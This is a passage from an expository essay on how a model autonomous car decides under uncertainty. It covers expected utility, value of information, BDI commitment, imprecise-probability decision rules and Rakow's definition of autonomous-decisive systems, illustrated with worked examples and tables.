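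With the invented colour sensor from earlier, which is right 80 per cent of the time with independent errors, each red reading multiplies the odds by four:

| Red readings in a row | Odds of fast to slow | P(fast) | Expected utility of turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4:1 | 0.800 | −19.20 |
| 2 | 16:1 | 0.941 | −4.94 |
| 3 | 64:1 | 0.985 | −0.55 |
| 4 | 256:1 | 0.996 | +0.61 |

It takes four readings to justify the turn. If the readings shared one fault instead of having independent errors, P(fast) would stay at 0.8 and turning would never be justified.

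A penalty of 100 is far too small for a real car, because at the threshold one turn in 101 ends in a collision. If the designers set the penalty at a million, Ego needs ten red readings in a row before it turns. The larger the penalty, the closer the threshold gets to certainty, and the more Ego behaves as if it had Rakow's ranked list, on which no number of successful turns can make up for a collision. With the list, the designers don't have to put a figure on a collision, but Ego has to refuse the turn at any probability below 1.

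### Acting in order to find out

After two red readings, driving straight on is the better choice, with a utility of 0. Suppose Ego could first slow down and take more readings without losing utility, which Rakow's car cannot do. One more reading would be worthless, because even a red one would raise P(fast) only to 0.985 and Ego would drive on regardless.

Two more readings can change the decision, because if both are red, P(fast) rises to 0.996 and Ego turns. In 1,000 such encounters, Ego would average about 602 safe turns and 2.35 collisions, and would drive straight on the rest of the time. Its total would be 602 − 235 = 367 points, or about 0.37 per encounter. This gain is the *value of information* of the two readings. Slowing down to get them is worthwhile as long as the delay loses Ego less than 0.37 points. Three more readings would be worth 0.43 and four 0.61. Perfect knowledge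 of Other's type would be worth 0.94, since Ego could then turn safely whenever Other is fast.

In a POMDP, planners calculate such values with a recursive equation. In its usual form, for a task that ends after a limited number of steps, the value of a belief state b is

V(b) = max over actions a of [ Σₛ b(s) · R(s, a) + Σₒ P(o | b, a) · V(b′) ]

The first sum is the expected immediate utility of the action, where R(s, a) is what action a yields in state s. The second sum is the average value of the belief b′ that Ego will hold afterwards, taken over all observations o that it might make. To find b′, the planner predicts how the action changes the state and then applies Bayes' theorem to the observation:

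b′(s′) is proportional to P(o | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

Taking another reading has no immediate utility, so its whole value comes from the second sum. In Ego's case, that sum is 0 with one reading left and 0.37 with two left. A planner that looked only one reading ahead would therefore assign no value to taking another reading.

Rakow's framework cannot accommodate this calculation. Inside each alternative reality, the simulated Ego already has access to Other's type, so another reading cannot improve its choices. The real Ego may still slow down and look if doing so is among the best actions given its belief, but never for the information it might gain.

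Designers can also make gaining information the goal. *Control Synthesis in Partially Observable Environments for Complex Perception-Related Objectives* (Xuan and Wang, 2025) describes planning for a drone that has to locate a target on a grid. The drone's sensor detects the target only when the target is under the drone or on a neighbouring square, and then reports only a quadrant, such as north-west. If the target is directly north, the sensor reports north-west or north-east with equal probability. If the target is under the drone, all four quadrants are equally likely. The drone finishes its task when its belief assigns some square a probability above a set threshold. This goal would be hard to express as a condition on the drone's and target's positions, because the drone might be right above the target and still be unsure where the target is.

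In Xuan and Wang's version of the value equation, V(b) is the highest probability with which the drone can complete its task. Solving the equation for every belief is infeasible because there are infinitely many. But one action leads to only five new beliefs, one for each observation the drone's sensor can make. If the drone can move in four directions, there are 20 branches per step and about ten trillion after ten steps. Xuan and Wang therefore use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates a sample of these branches and concentrates on the promising ones. They show that its choices converge to the best policy as the number of simulations grows.

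A confidence threshold depends only on how sure the drone is, so if the drone's model of its sensor is wrong, it can become confident about the wrong square and finish its task there. Ego's expected-utility rule has the same weakness, but it ties the required confidence to the harm a mistake would cause.

### When to keep a plan

Rakow's Ego drives forward because that is the first move of a good plan, then plans again from scratch. *Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents* can keep a plan for longer. In *Managing Different Sources of Uncertainty in a BDI Framework*, Bauters, McAreavey and colleagues describe beliefs as the agent's understanding of its environment, desires as the states it would like to bring about, and intentions as the desires it has chosen to act on. As a BDI agent, Ego might want both to enter the side road and to keep its speed. Once it intends to turn, it can signal and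 slow down without reconsidering the turn at every step.

Constant replanning takes a lot of computation. To find the best actions for a belief, Rakow's method searches for a strategy that reaches a given rank, and repeats the search for different ranks and for each possible first action. Rakow notes that the search is *2EXPTIME-complete*. In the worst case, its computing time grows doubly exponentially with the problem's size n, roughly as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, which is 256 for n = 3, 65,536 for n = 4, and over four billion for n = 5.

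Ego can hold only finitely many beliefs, so the designers could calculate the best actions for each one in advance and store them in a table. But the table might be very large. The 24 starting situations that Ego can represent can be combined into 2²⁴ − 1, or nearly 17 million, possible beliefs before either car has moved.

Bauters and colleagues address a similar problem. BDI programs must react quickly, but most theories of uncertainty don't account for computing time. Representing 20 yes-or-no facts in the usual way requires a weight for each of about a million possible worlds. The researchers instead store unrelated beliefs separately, such as those about a car's fuel and those about the rain. Two stores of ten facts each need only 2,048 weights in total. The researchers also identify a restricted logical language in which an agent can revise its beliefs quickly.

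A committed agent needs a rule for when to give up its plan. Rakow does not include one in her framework, but she sketches how to add it. The strategies that Ego believes to be best at each step can count as its current intention. A commitment rule could then require at least some of them to remain best after the next change of belief, and an engineer could specify when the rule applies. In the slow case, no sensible rule should hold Ego to its plan to turn after the blue reading.

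With the utilities from the previous example, Ego plans to turn after four red readings. A blue fifth reading then brings the odds back to 64:1 and lowers the expected utility of turning to −0.55. If Ego can change its plan without losing utility, it should drive straight on. If swerving back into its lane would lose it more than 0.55 in utility, it should keep the plan. When changing the plan loses no utility, commitment can only save computing time, and it makes Ego's decisions worse.

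Some events, such as a car skidding off the road, require a new plan immediately. In other situations, a built-in rule can prevent unnecessary replanning. Rakow's example is a slippery road on a cold January morning, which a car can safely assume will still be slippery a millisecond later. She wants belief formations to make replanning "rare and triggered sufficiently early". Ego's sensor only just meets the second condition, because it shows the right colour when Ego reaches x = 2, the last place where a change of plan can still prevent a collision.

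A car's commitment to a strategy also helps other drivers. In the Oldenburg group's procedure for resolving conflicts, car A may ask car B whether it will slow down, and use the answer in its own plan. If B reconsiders its strategy at every step, its answer describes only what it would do at that moment, so A cannot rely on it.

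## Acting on imprecise beliefs

Suppose Ego has to reach a filling station by the shortest route and knows only that the station is either to its left or to its right. Its belief contains one alternative reality for each side. In both realities, the best strategy is to turn towards the station. But the real Ego has to steer left or right, and it can't work out which from this strategy. Rakow uses the example to show that a system can have a clear best strategy and still be unable to choose an action.

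An imprecise belief leaves open several realities or several probability values. This is often harmless. If Ego didn't know the colour of the station's roof, for example, it would turn the same way in every reality. Having several good actions is also harmless. In another of Rakow's examples, Ego is sure that there is a station on each side, so it will reach one whichever way it turns.

### Decisive strategies

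A possible-worlds strategy is *decisive* in a belief if it prescribes the same action at every present state in every reality of that belief. Since a strategy may depend on the believed past, the action must also be the same for every past that leads to those states. "Turn towards the station" is not decisive when the station may be on either side. "Turn left" is always decisive, but it is not the best strategy in a reality where the station is on the right. Ego can decide by its belief only if some strategy is both best and decisive.

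Ego can also be undecided because it is unsure of its own position. In Rakow's example from 2022, Ego lacks the hard belief that it started at x = 1 and thinks that it may have started at x = 2. Its sensor shows red, so it believes in a fast car in both realities. If Ego is at x = 1, it has to drive forward and turn one step later. If it is at x = 2, it is already at the junction and should turn now. Turning at x = 1 is impossible and would violate even the first goal, while driving forward from x = 2 would lose the turn. (For the immediate turn to be safe, Other has to start at x = 5 or beyond in that reality. From x = 4, a fast car would reach the junction in the same step as Ego. Ego would therefore also have to lack the hard belief that Other is never beyond x = 4.)

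### When Other may be slow or fast

Glare has again blinded Ego's colour sensor. Ego is at (2, 1), and its belief contains one reality with a slow car and one with a fast car. Whether Ego is undecided depends on what "best" means within a belief, and Rakow's papers support two interpretations.

Under Rakow's written definition, one strategy dominates another in a belief if it does so in all of the belief's realities. A best strategy must then be unbeaten in each reality separately. It must turn against a fast car, because turning achieves all three goals, and drive straight on against a slow one. No single action fits both cases, so Rakow lists a belief in which Other may be red or blue as an example of indecision.

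Her proof sketches use a different test. She merges all the realities into one large graph and finds how far down the goal list a strategy can guarantee to get, whichever reality is true. An action counts as best if Ego can take it at every present state and still guarantee that level. No strategy lets Ego turn safely against a slow car, so the guaranteed level for this belief is "no collision". Driving straight on is Ego's only best action, because it guarantees that level and turning does not.

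| Belief | Best action, reality by reality | Best action, by guaranteed level |
|---|---|---|
| Station left or right | none | none |
| Start at x = 1 or x = 2, Other fast | none | none |
| Ego at (2, 1), Other slow or fast | none | straight on |
| The same, but a third car may be about to hit Ego whatever it does | none | turn or straight on |

The two tests agree on the first two beliefs because Ego could achieve the same number of goals in every reality if it knew which one was true. They disagree when, even with that knowledge, Ego could achieve fewer goals in one reality than in another.

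Comparing actions one reality at a time shows designers that Ego lacks something it needs, but it doesn't determine what Ego should do, and Ego cannot stop. Choosing by the guaranteed level makes Ego cautious in the third row but reckless in the invented case in the fourth. In that case, no action can guarantee that Ego avoids a collision in all three realities, so turning into a slow car's path ranks no worse than driving straight on. Designers could fix this case by ignoring realities in which every action achieves the same level.

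Rakow probably has the reality-by-reality test in mind. One of her remedies for indecision is to weaken the goals to "if you are uncertain, choose the safe option". By guaranteed level, Ego would already choose the safe option in the third row, and nobody would need to change its goals. (Her 2023 definition of the best actions contains a separate slip. It admits any action that a dominant strategy prescribes at some present state, and omits the condition that the strategy be decisive. Combined with the guaranteed level, it would permit the turn, because "turn only if Other is fast" also guarantees freedom from collision. The surrounding text and the proof sketch both include the missing condition.)

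### Ways out of indecision

Rakow thinks designers should aim for a system that never forms a belief that leaves it without a best, decisive strategy. Her theory of autonomous decisions assumes that they have achieved this.

Better sensors are one way to make beliefs more precise. If Ego's distance sensor worked, a reading at (2, 1) would show Other at x = 3 if it is slow and at x = 2 if it is fast, just in time for the decision. A reading one step earlier would not distinguish the two types, because both start at x = 4. Sometimes the system already has the information it needs. Rakow gives the Ego that is unsure of its start the same sensors as before, including one for its own position. A belief formation that used the position reading would remove the uncertainty.

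Built-in knowledge can replace a sensor. For example, the hard belief "Ego started at x = 1" rules out the reality in which Ego is already at the junction. But a false hard belief can make Ego act just as decisively as a true one.

Ego could also look for more information before it decides. Rakow expects her framework to handle systems that explore, such as a robot that searches a maze and keeps track of where it has been. But Ego's simulations assign no value to gaining information, so driving on to read a road sign that points to the filling station would count only as a detour. The designers would have to include the search in Ego's goals, for example by ranking "read the sign before turning" above "take the shortest route". Driving on to the sign is then the best choice in both realities.

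The safe-option goal also needs some care, because goals describe runs, and "uncertain" describes Ego's belief. No single reality is uncertain about whether Other is fast. The designers need a fact that can stand for the uncertainty inside a reality. If *blind* means that glare has blinded the sensor, they could replace the third goal, ◇ (yₑ = 3), with

blind ∨ ◇ (yₑ = 3)

When there is glare from the start, Ego now meets this goal without turning. Driving straight on achieves all the goals in both realities, so it is best by either test. But Ego then never turns while it is blinded, even when the other car is fast, as three in ten are, and turning would be safe.

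At the filling station, there is no safe option of this kind, since left and right are equally risky. An option that is safe for one car may also be bad for traffic, as when Waymo's taxis stopped in the street during the San Francisco power cut.

### Sets of probabilities

If Ego assigns probabilities to its realities, it can always calculate which action has the highest expected utility. But the designers may not have exact figures. Earlier examples used a colour sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that tests show only that the sensor is right between 70 and 90 per cent of the time. Each value in that range gives a different probability that Other is fast, so Ego's belief is a *set* of probabilities.

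As before, a safe turn has a utility of +1, a collision −100 and driving straight on 0. Slow and fast cars are equally common, and the sensor's errors are independent.

| Red readings in a row | P(fast) | Expected utility of turning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.845 to 0.988 | −14.67 to −0.23 |
| 3 | 0.927 to 0.9986 | −6.37 to +0.86 |
| 4 | 0.967 to 0.9998 | −2.30 to +0.98 |
| 5 | 0.986 to 0.99998 | −0.44 to +1.00 |
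| 6 | 0.994 to 0.999998 | +0.38 to +1.00 |

After two readings, turning isn't worthwhile at any sensor reliability in the range, and after six, it is worthwhile at all of them. In between, the decision depends on the sensor's exact reliability, which nobody knows. With four readings, for example, turning is worthwhile if the reliability is above about 0.76.

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases:

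- *Maximin* judges each action by its lowest expected utility in the set, and picks the action for which this is highest.
- *Maximality* permits an action unless some single alternative has a higher expected utility at every probability in the set.
- *E-admissibility*, which the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed, permits an action if it has the highest expected utility for at least one probability in the set.

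After four red readings, the worst-case value is −2.30 for turning and 0 for driving straight on, so maximin selects driving straight on. Maximality permits both actions because neither is better across the whole range of reliabilities. E-admissibility also permits both, since turning is best at a reliability of 0.9 and driving straight on is best at 0.7.

A third option shows where maximality and E-admissibility differ. Suppose Ego could toss a coin to choose between turning and driving straight on, losing 0.05 points to the delay. The toss would be worth between −1.20 and +0.44. Whatever the sensor's true reliability, either turning or driving straight on would be better than the toss, so E-admissibility rules the toss out. Maximality permits it, because turning is worse than the toss at the low end of the range and driving straight on is worse at the high end. This favours E-admissibility,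 since it seems pointless to permit an action that cannot be the best one. In defence of maximality, there is no single alternative that Ego should have preferred to the toss.

### The case for caution, and what it loses

Maximin gives Ego an answer in every case except ties, and the answer comes with a guarantee. It also fits a common intuition. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill, 2018) illustrates this with two urns of black and white balls. Someone has drawn from one urn a million times, with replacement, and half the draws were black. Nobody has drawn from the other. A person with exact probabilities might assign 1/2 to black for both urns and would then have to be indifferent between betting on them. Many people prefer the urn with the long record. Maximin permits this because the worst-case probability for the unknown urn may be lower, say 1/4.

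An older objection is that anyone without exact probabilities can be led into a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Hill replies that this assumes a person's highest buying price for a bet equals their lowest selling price. Someone who knows only that an urn of 100 balls contains at least 10 black balls and at least 20 white ones might pay up to $100,000 for a bet that yields $1 million if a black ball is drawn, and sell the same bet for no less than $800,000. These prices do not lead to a certain loss.

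Critics usually object that maximin is too cautious. If the lower limit of the sensor's reliability were 0.5 instead of 0.7, a red reading might carry no information. The worst-case probability of a fast car would then stay at 0.5 even after a thousand red readings, and Ego would never turn.

Maximality and E-admissibility avoid this pessimism, but they leave Ego with two permitted actions and no way to choose between them. Levi proposed comparing the permitted actions by how badly they can turn out, which here brings Ego back to driving straight on. Ego could also choose at random, but simulations suggest that this works poorly.

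*A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions* (Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which programs bet on tosses of a simulated coin without knowing its bias. In each game, they watched four tosses and could then bet on the fifth or abstain. They kept all their observations for later games. The experiment consisted of 1,000 tests of 1,000 games for each of five biases. A program called Stan used exact probabilities and initially treated all biases as equally likely. Others began with a set of probability distributions, updated each one by Bayes' theorem and applied various decision rules.

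In this game, a player with an exact probability never gains by abstaining. If p is its probability of heads and δ is the randomly chosen price of a ticket, a bet on heads is worth p − δ on average and a bet on tails is worth δ − p, so one of them is always at least zero. Stan therefore never abstained. The maximin player abstained whenever the price fell inside its range for p, which happened in about 77 of every 1,000 games. Another player, Dominance, chose at random among heads, tails and abstaining in about as many games. It was most often in overall loss and had the lowest payoffs after the first five games.

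In earlier simulations by Radzvilas and colleagues, players with wider sets of probabilities learned more slowly and made worse decisions, and no decision rule removed the problem. In their 2024 study, they also tried Dempster's rule, which never gives wider ranges than Bayesian updating of the same set. It reduced the maximin player's abstentions only from about 77 to 76.

These results apply only partly to Ego. The coin's tosses were independent and its bias never changed, so the evidence was ideal. No bet could lose more than one point, so caution had little benefit. Ego risks 100 points to gain one, and its sensor may have a fault that no number of readings would reveal. Under those conditions, a player that abstains too often may still do better than one that relies on a precise but wrong estimate.

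### When a reading makes a belief less precise

When Ego holds a set of probabilities, a new observation can widen their range, whatever Ego observes. Statisticians call this *dilation*. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied it in detail in 1993.

Suppose slow and fast cars are equally common, so the probability that Other is fast is exactly 0.5. The colour sensor makes no random errors, but its wires may be crossed, in which case it always swaps red and blue. The designers know only that the probability of crossed wires is between 0.1 and 0.9. If the sensor shows red, Other is fast if the wires are in order and slow if they are crossed. If it shows blue, the reverse is true. Crossed and uncrossed wires each have a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, so after the sensor shows either colour, the probability that Other is fast changes from exactly 0.5 to that whole range.

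This can leave Ego better off not observing, even when the observation is free. For example, a minor manoeuvre might be worth +3 if Other is fast and −2 if it is slow. Before looking at the sensor, Ego expects to gain 0.5 points and would go ahead. After Ego sees either colour, the manoeuvre's worst-case expected value is −1.5, so a maximin Ego declines and gets nothing. By its earlier calculation, it would have done better to switch off the sensor. This cannot happen with exact probabilities, because Ego can always act as if it had not looked.

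Some defenders of imprecise probabilities accept dilation as correct. They argue that the reading makes the answer about Other depend on the wiring, which is completely uncertain, so the answer about Other should be completely uncertain too. That may describe the evidence fairly, but Ego still needs a way to decide what to do. A better solution is for Ego to choose a complete plan before it looks. The plan "go ahead whatever the colour" is worth 0.5 points however likely it is that the wires are crossed, and maximin ranks it above any plan that depends on the colour. Ego then has to stick to the plan after the reading, but Rakow's Ego would abandon it because it simulates afresh at every step.

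### Confidence that depends on the stakes

Hill objects to using the same set of probabilities for every decision. A set wide enough for a billion-dollar bet would make a person too cautious about a one-dollar bet. He proposes a *confidence ranking*, a series of sets, each containing the one before. Larger sets represent vaguer beliefs that the person holds with more confidence. The higher the stakes, the larger the set the person should use.

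The engineers who built Ego's sensor might have the following ranking for its reliability. The last column gives the lowest expected utility of turning after four red readings.

| Confidence | Reliability | Worst case for turning |
|---|---|---|
| low | 0.80 | +0.61 |
| medium | 0.77 to 0.83 | +0.20 |
| high | 0.70 to 0.90 | −2.30 |

When carrying a full load of passengers, Ego should use the bottom row and drive straight on. A small delivery robot on a pavement might face the same choice with every gain and loss a thousand times smaller, and it could use one of the upper rows and turn. Under expected utility with exact probabilities, or maximin with a fixed set of probabilities, the two machines would have to act alike, because multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number doesn't change how the actions rank.

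Hill's proposal also separates evidence from caution. If a designer writes "0.7 to 0.9" into a maximin planner, an inspector cannot tell whether tests produced that range or the designer wanted the car to be cautious. In Hill's scheme, experts supply the confidence ranking, and whoever is responsible for the values at stake decides how much confidence each kind of decision requires. For an autonomous car, engineers could supply the ranking and a regulator could set the required confidence.

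Hill's scheme can use any of the decision rules for sets, and it has the difficulties of whichever rule it uses. Maximin can compare any two actions, but it violates *independence*, the principle that mixing the same third option into two others should not reverse the preference between them. Hill's unanimity rule, which corresponds to maximality, satisfies independence but leaves some pairs of actions unranked. He considers both rules defensible.

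He also sets aside how evidence should change a person's confidence, which matters a lot for a machine that constantly takes new readings. Suppose Ego's sensor shows red five times and blue five times for the same car. Whichever type the car is, this result is about 69 times as likely at a reliability of 0.7 as at 0.9. Ego should now have less confidence in 0.9, but a planner that updates the probability of a fast car separately for each reliability keeps both values in its set.

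### Planning with ranges instead of numbers

A *robust POMDP* extends planning under partial observability to sets of probabilities. The designers specify ranges for the probabilities of each action's effects on the state and of each observation. The planner then looks for the strategy with the highest worst-case value over the whole task. This applies maximin to a sequence of decisions, and researchers often describe it as a game in which nature picks the least favourable probabilities within the ranges.

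Eline Bovy and colleagues showed in 2024 that different assumptions about when nature picks the uncertain probabilities turn the same robust POMDP into different games, with different best strategies and values. In Ego's case, one assumption is that the sensor has a single unknown reliability between 0.7 and 0.9, and another is that its reliability can vary within that range from one reading to the next.

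After four red readings the distinction makes no difference, since the worst case is 0.7 every time. Suppose the readings are red, red and blue:

| Assumption | P(fast) after red, red, blue |
|---|---|
| One fixed reliability | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| A new reliability for each reading | 0.38 to 0.97 |

If the sensor's reliability is fixed, the blue reading cancels exactly one of the red ones. If reliability can change between readings, the worst case combines two weak red readings with a strong blue one, and Ego can no longer determine which type is more likely. A fixed value suits differences between individual manufactured sensors. A varying value suits changing glare or rain, although real weather doesn't tend to weaken only the red readings. Using the varying model for a sensor with a fixed fault makes the car give up turns it could have justified, while using the fixed model for a sensor affected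 by weather makes the car's range of beliefs too narrow.

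## Deciding by the content of a belief

Suppose the wires of Ego's colour sensor are permanently crossed, so that it shows red cars as blue and blue cars as red at any distance. Ego trusts the sensor and holds the rule that red cars are fast and blue cars are slow. It therefore mistakes every slow car for a fast one and every fast car for a slow one, and no later reading corrects the error.

Rakow imagines an engineer who knows about the fault. The engineer leaves the sensor and Ego's beliefs as they are and adds a rule that makes Ego drive straight on if it believes a red car is coming and turn if it believes a blue car is coming.

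| | Other is slow (blue) | Other is fast (red) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor shows | red, then red again | blue, then blue again |
| Ego believes | Other is fast | Other is slow |
| Best action by that belief | turn | straight on |
| Result of that action | collision | no collision, turn missed |
| Action under the engineer's rule | straight on | turn |
| Result of that action | no collision | turn completed safely |

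If Ego acts on its belief, it gets both cases wrong. If it follows the rule, it does as well as a car that knows Other's type, but it turns exactly when its own simulation of the turn ends in a crash, so none of its own reasons explain its success.

Rakow calls a decision *autonomous* if it follows rationally from what the system believes, and *automatic* if the system applies a rule fixed at design time that does not follow from its beliefs. She concedes that autonomous decisions are not always better, as the table shows.

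An automatic rule can also determine what a system does when its beliefs don't identify a best action. In another of Rakow's examples, Ego doesn't know whether it started at x = 1 or x = 2, so it has no single best first move. An engineer who knows that Ego always starts at x = 1 can program the right sequence of moves without telling Ego where it starts.

### The definition of an autonomous-decisive system

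Rakow's definition from 2022 has four clauses. A system is autonomous-decisive if:

1. It chooses its actions by a belief-based strategy.
2. After every history it may observe, it takes an action that a dominant possible-worlds strategy prescribes in its current belief.
3. That possible-worlds strategy is decisive, so it prescribes the same action at every present state the system considers possible.
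4. No strategy that uses the same observations gets further down the goal list in the design-time world.

Only the second clause separates the two kinds of system, because the engineer's rule also takes Ego's belief as its input and so satisfies the first. When Ego is at (2, 1) and believes that Other is slow, the rule requires a turn. But driving straight on avoids a collision and turning does not, so no dominant strategy in that belief prescribes the turn.

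The third clause excludes the Ego that is unsure of its starting tile, since its best strategy is not decisive.

Without the fourth clause, which concerns results, a system with absurd beliefs would qualify as long as it acted on them consistently. With crossed wires, an Ego that acts on its belief drives into every slow car, so the only goal on its list that it guarantees is the first, to make no impossible move. A strategy that does the opposite on the same readings guarantees both that goal and freedom from collision. Ego therefore fails the fourth clause if it acts on its belief, and the second if it obeys the engineer. It can be autonomous-decisive with this sensor only if it forms its beliefs differently, for example by taking a red reading as a sign of a slow car.

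(Rakow's wording of the fourth clause is that no such strategy "dominates" the system's own. Under her definition of dominance, two strategies that do equally well dominate each other. Taken literally, the clause would exclude a system that merely ties with the best strategy, so she must mean that none does better.)

In 2023, Rakow changed the benchmark in the fourth clause. The system now has to match the best strategy that has access to every fact in the design-time world, including facts its sensors cannot detect. She calls a system that does this *optimal* autonomous-decisive. She also separated this standard from deciding autonomously, so the Ego with crossed wires that trusts its sensor and crashes does decide autonomously, but it isn't optimal.

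The two benchmarks give different results when Ego's sensors are too poor for its task. Suppose glare has blinded the colour sensor of the earlier Ego, which believes every oncoming car is slow and always drives straight on. Its third goal is the revised one, "if Other is fast, Ego eventually turns". A strategy based only on Ego's position can guarantee no more than freedom from collision, and Ego guarantees that, so it is autonomous-decisive by the 2022 definition. A strategy that uses Other's type can guarantee all three goals, so Ego is not optimal by the 2023 definition.

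The older benchmark measures whether the system makes the best use of its sensors, and the newer one measures whether those sensors are good enough. Rakow needed the newer one because in 2023 she asked which information is relevant to a mission. If the benchmark lost its colour sensor whenever Ego did, comparing the two could not show that Ego needs one.

### Does a decision have to follow from the belief?

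Rakow doesn't set out her case for this in one place, but her two papers contain the following argument:

1. An autonomous system makes its own decisions about its actions, without an outside supervisor.
2. To decide is to compare what the options would lead to and to take the one that promises most.
3. A system without access to the facts can make this comparison only within its belief.
4. If its action doesn't follow from the comparison, someone or something else made the choice. In the example, the engineer made it at design time.
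5. Therefore, a system decides autonomously only if its action follows from the content of its belief.

The fourth premise is the easiest to attack. Engineers also wrote Ego's goals, the way it forms beliefs, the program that searches for the best strategy, and the rule that it should do whatever is best according to its belief. If a choice settled at design time isn't Ego's own, then Ego never makes a choice of its own.

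Rakow would have to answer that the two rules require different things of the engineer. He had to know what would go wrong, and what Ego should do about it, to write the patch for the crossed wires. He only needs a good model of how the road works to install a planner, which then finds the right action in situations he never considered. If a mechanic repairs the wires and nobody removes the patch, Ego recognises slow cars correctly and turns into them. Without the patch, it would drive correctly from the first junction after the repair.

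Rakow gives this as the practical reason for preferring autonomous systems. In an unforeseen situation, an automatic system may have no rule that applies. Its rules are also hard to test on the road, because the conditions that trigger them may be rare. An autonomous system constantly makes predictions, so engineers can monitor how good they are. These advantages depend on a robust world model. An autonomous Ego that cannot represent a junction at x = 4 will handle it no better than an automatic system with no rule for it. Monitoring also would not have exposed the crossed wires, because after one blue reading Ego predicts another and gets it.

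The third premise seems to conflict with cases in which people rightly act against their own impression. A pilot in cloud who feels that the aircraft is level has learned to follow the instruments when they show a steep bank. Her beliefs taken together still support what she does, because she also believes that her sense of balance is unreliable in cloud. Ego, by contrast, has no belief about its wires or the engineer's reasons. If the engineer had replaced the rule about perceived colours in Ego's knowledge base with "the sensor swaps red and blue", Ego would make the same moves, but because of what it believes. Rakow suggests in a footnote that the engineer might not have bothered because the sensor perhaps swaps colours only under certain conditions and a patch was less work.

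An Ego with the corrected belief and an Ego with the patch behave identically, turning for the same cars and driving past the same ones. On Dennett's view, a system has whatever beliefs best predict its behaviour. Both Egos therefore believe that Other is fast when they turn, because a rational car with Ego's goals would turn only then. On that view, Rakow's example describes a car that believes the truth and has a misleading label on one of its internal states. To defend her description, Rakow needs a fact about what Ego believes that doesn't depend on its actions. There is such a fact for an engineered system like Ego, which runs simulations on a stored model of the road in which Other is slow. Such a fact is much harder to establish for a trained neural network.

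#### Lookup tables

Rakow's definition also conflicts with her prose when it comes to tables. Suppose the designers have stored the best action for each of Ego's beliefs in a table. At the junction, Ego forms its belief, looks up the entry and acts, without simulating anything. Rakow describes automatic systems as playing out decisions that someone made at design time, and every entry in this table is such a decision. But her definition treats a strategy as a mathematical function from beliefs to actions, regardless of how the system computes it, so the table satisfies the definition.

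It seems better to follow the definition here. The table gives the same answer as the simulation for every belief that can arise, so it adapts to new readings equally well. Otherwise, a car that stores the results of its simulation would change from autonomous to automatic on its second visit to the same junction. The engineer's patch differs because its entries contradict the beliefs they belong to.

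A smaller table is more of a problem for the definition. With the original sensor, which errs only at a distance, Ego could drive by the two-line table of colour readings discussed earlier with Block's conversation machine. Suppose a car chooses its moves from this table while a separate program forms all of Ego's usual beliefs, which nothing reads. Every action still matches the car's belief at that moment. The table and a proper belief-based strategy are the same function, so the definition can't exclude this car, even though its beliefs don't influence what it does.

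An engineer could test for the difference by overwriting the belief, leaving the readings unchanged and seeing whether the action follows the new belief. Balcells and colleagues did something similar with the belief states of language models. If the definition required the action to follow the new belief in such a test, it would be closer to Rakow's phrase "based on the content of its beliefs".

To find out whether an autonomous-decisive system is possible, she looks for actions that work in the design-time world, then assigns each one a belief that would justify it. As long as the knowledge base permits a suitable belief, designers can therefore turn almost any successful automatic system into an autonomous one by relabelling its internal states. The only way to prevent this is to require more of the beliefs than that they justify the right actions.

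### Autonomy as independence from people

Engineers more often measure autonomy by how much a machine can do without human help. Rakow cites a ten-level scale by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. At the lowest level, people make all decisions, and at the highest, the machine decides everything and acts by itself. SAE International, an engineering association, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Rakow notes that the SAE standard avoids the word "autonomy".

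These scales measure how independent a system is of human help, while Rakow's definition concerns how it makes decisions. An Ego with the engineer's patch needs no help at the junction, so it is fully independent there, but its decisions are automatic. Conversely, a navigation program may compare every route in its model of the traffic and then wait for the driver to approve the best one. It chooses by the content of its belief but has no independence. Waymo's cars in San Francisco lost independence when they stopped to request confirmation at dark traffic signals, regardless of whether a fixed rule or a simulation triggered the request.

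Rakow argues that her notion nevertheless fits the usual understanding of autonomy. She cites the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis, who characterizes autonomous systems mainly by their ability to handle knowledge and adapt to changes in their environment. He requires perception, reflection, goal management, planning and self-adaptation. Her framework covers perception and planning well, but it doesn't describe how a system manages its goals, and she leaves reflection, meaning beliefs about beliefs, to later work. A car can therefore satisfy her definition and still lack much of what Sifakis requires.

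The SAE levels are more useful for finding out whether a car needs a safety driver, but they are little help in investigating why it turned, because two cars at the same level may have turned for different reasons.

### Strategies that an agent believes will succeed

Rakow calls a belief-based strategy a "doxastic strategy", after the Greek word for belief. In *The Logic of Doxastic Strategies*, Jiang and Naumov (2023) use the same term for a strategy that an agent has reason to believe will succeed, without having enough information to know that it will. The engineer's patch is a doxastic strategy in Rakow's sense, because its input is Ego's belief, but not in Jiang and Naumov's sense, because Ego believes that it will fail.

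Their main example is the American Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, which failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile on 25 February 1991. The system counted time in tenths of a second since it was switched on, and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. Its 24-bit register could not store 0.1 exactly, so each tick added an error of about 0.000000095 seconds. After more than 100 hours, the radar's clock and the launcher's clock differed by about 0.34 seconds, long enough for a Scud to travel over 500 metres. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 soldiers.

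The radar had measured the Scud's position and velocity correctly, so the system was right that it could intercept the missile. But it was wrong about how to do so, because the launch direction also depended on the time. Jiang and Naumov's logic distinguishes these two beliefs. Its formulas refer to the data X from which the belief is formed and the data T that the system trusts.

- Bₓᵀ φ, "X informs the belief that φ", is true if φ holds in every state that agrees with the actual one on X and in which all of T is trustworthy.
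- [C]ₓᵀ φ, "X informs a doxastic strategy of C to achieve φ", is true if a group C has one joint action that leads to φ from every such state, provided that T is still trustworthy afterwards.

For Ego at (2, 1), let X and T both consist of the colour reading. The wires are crossed and Other is slow, so the sensor shows red. This reading is consistent with two states: either Other is slow and the wires are crossed, or Other is fast and the wires are in order. The reading is trustworthy only in the second state, where turning is safe. It therefore informs a doxastic strategy to turn without a collision, but the first state is the actual one, so the turn ends in a collision.

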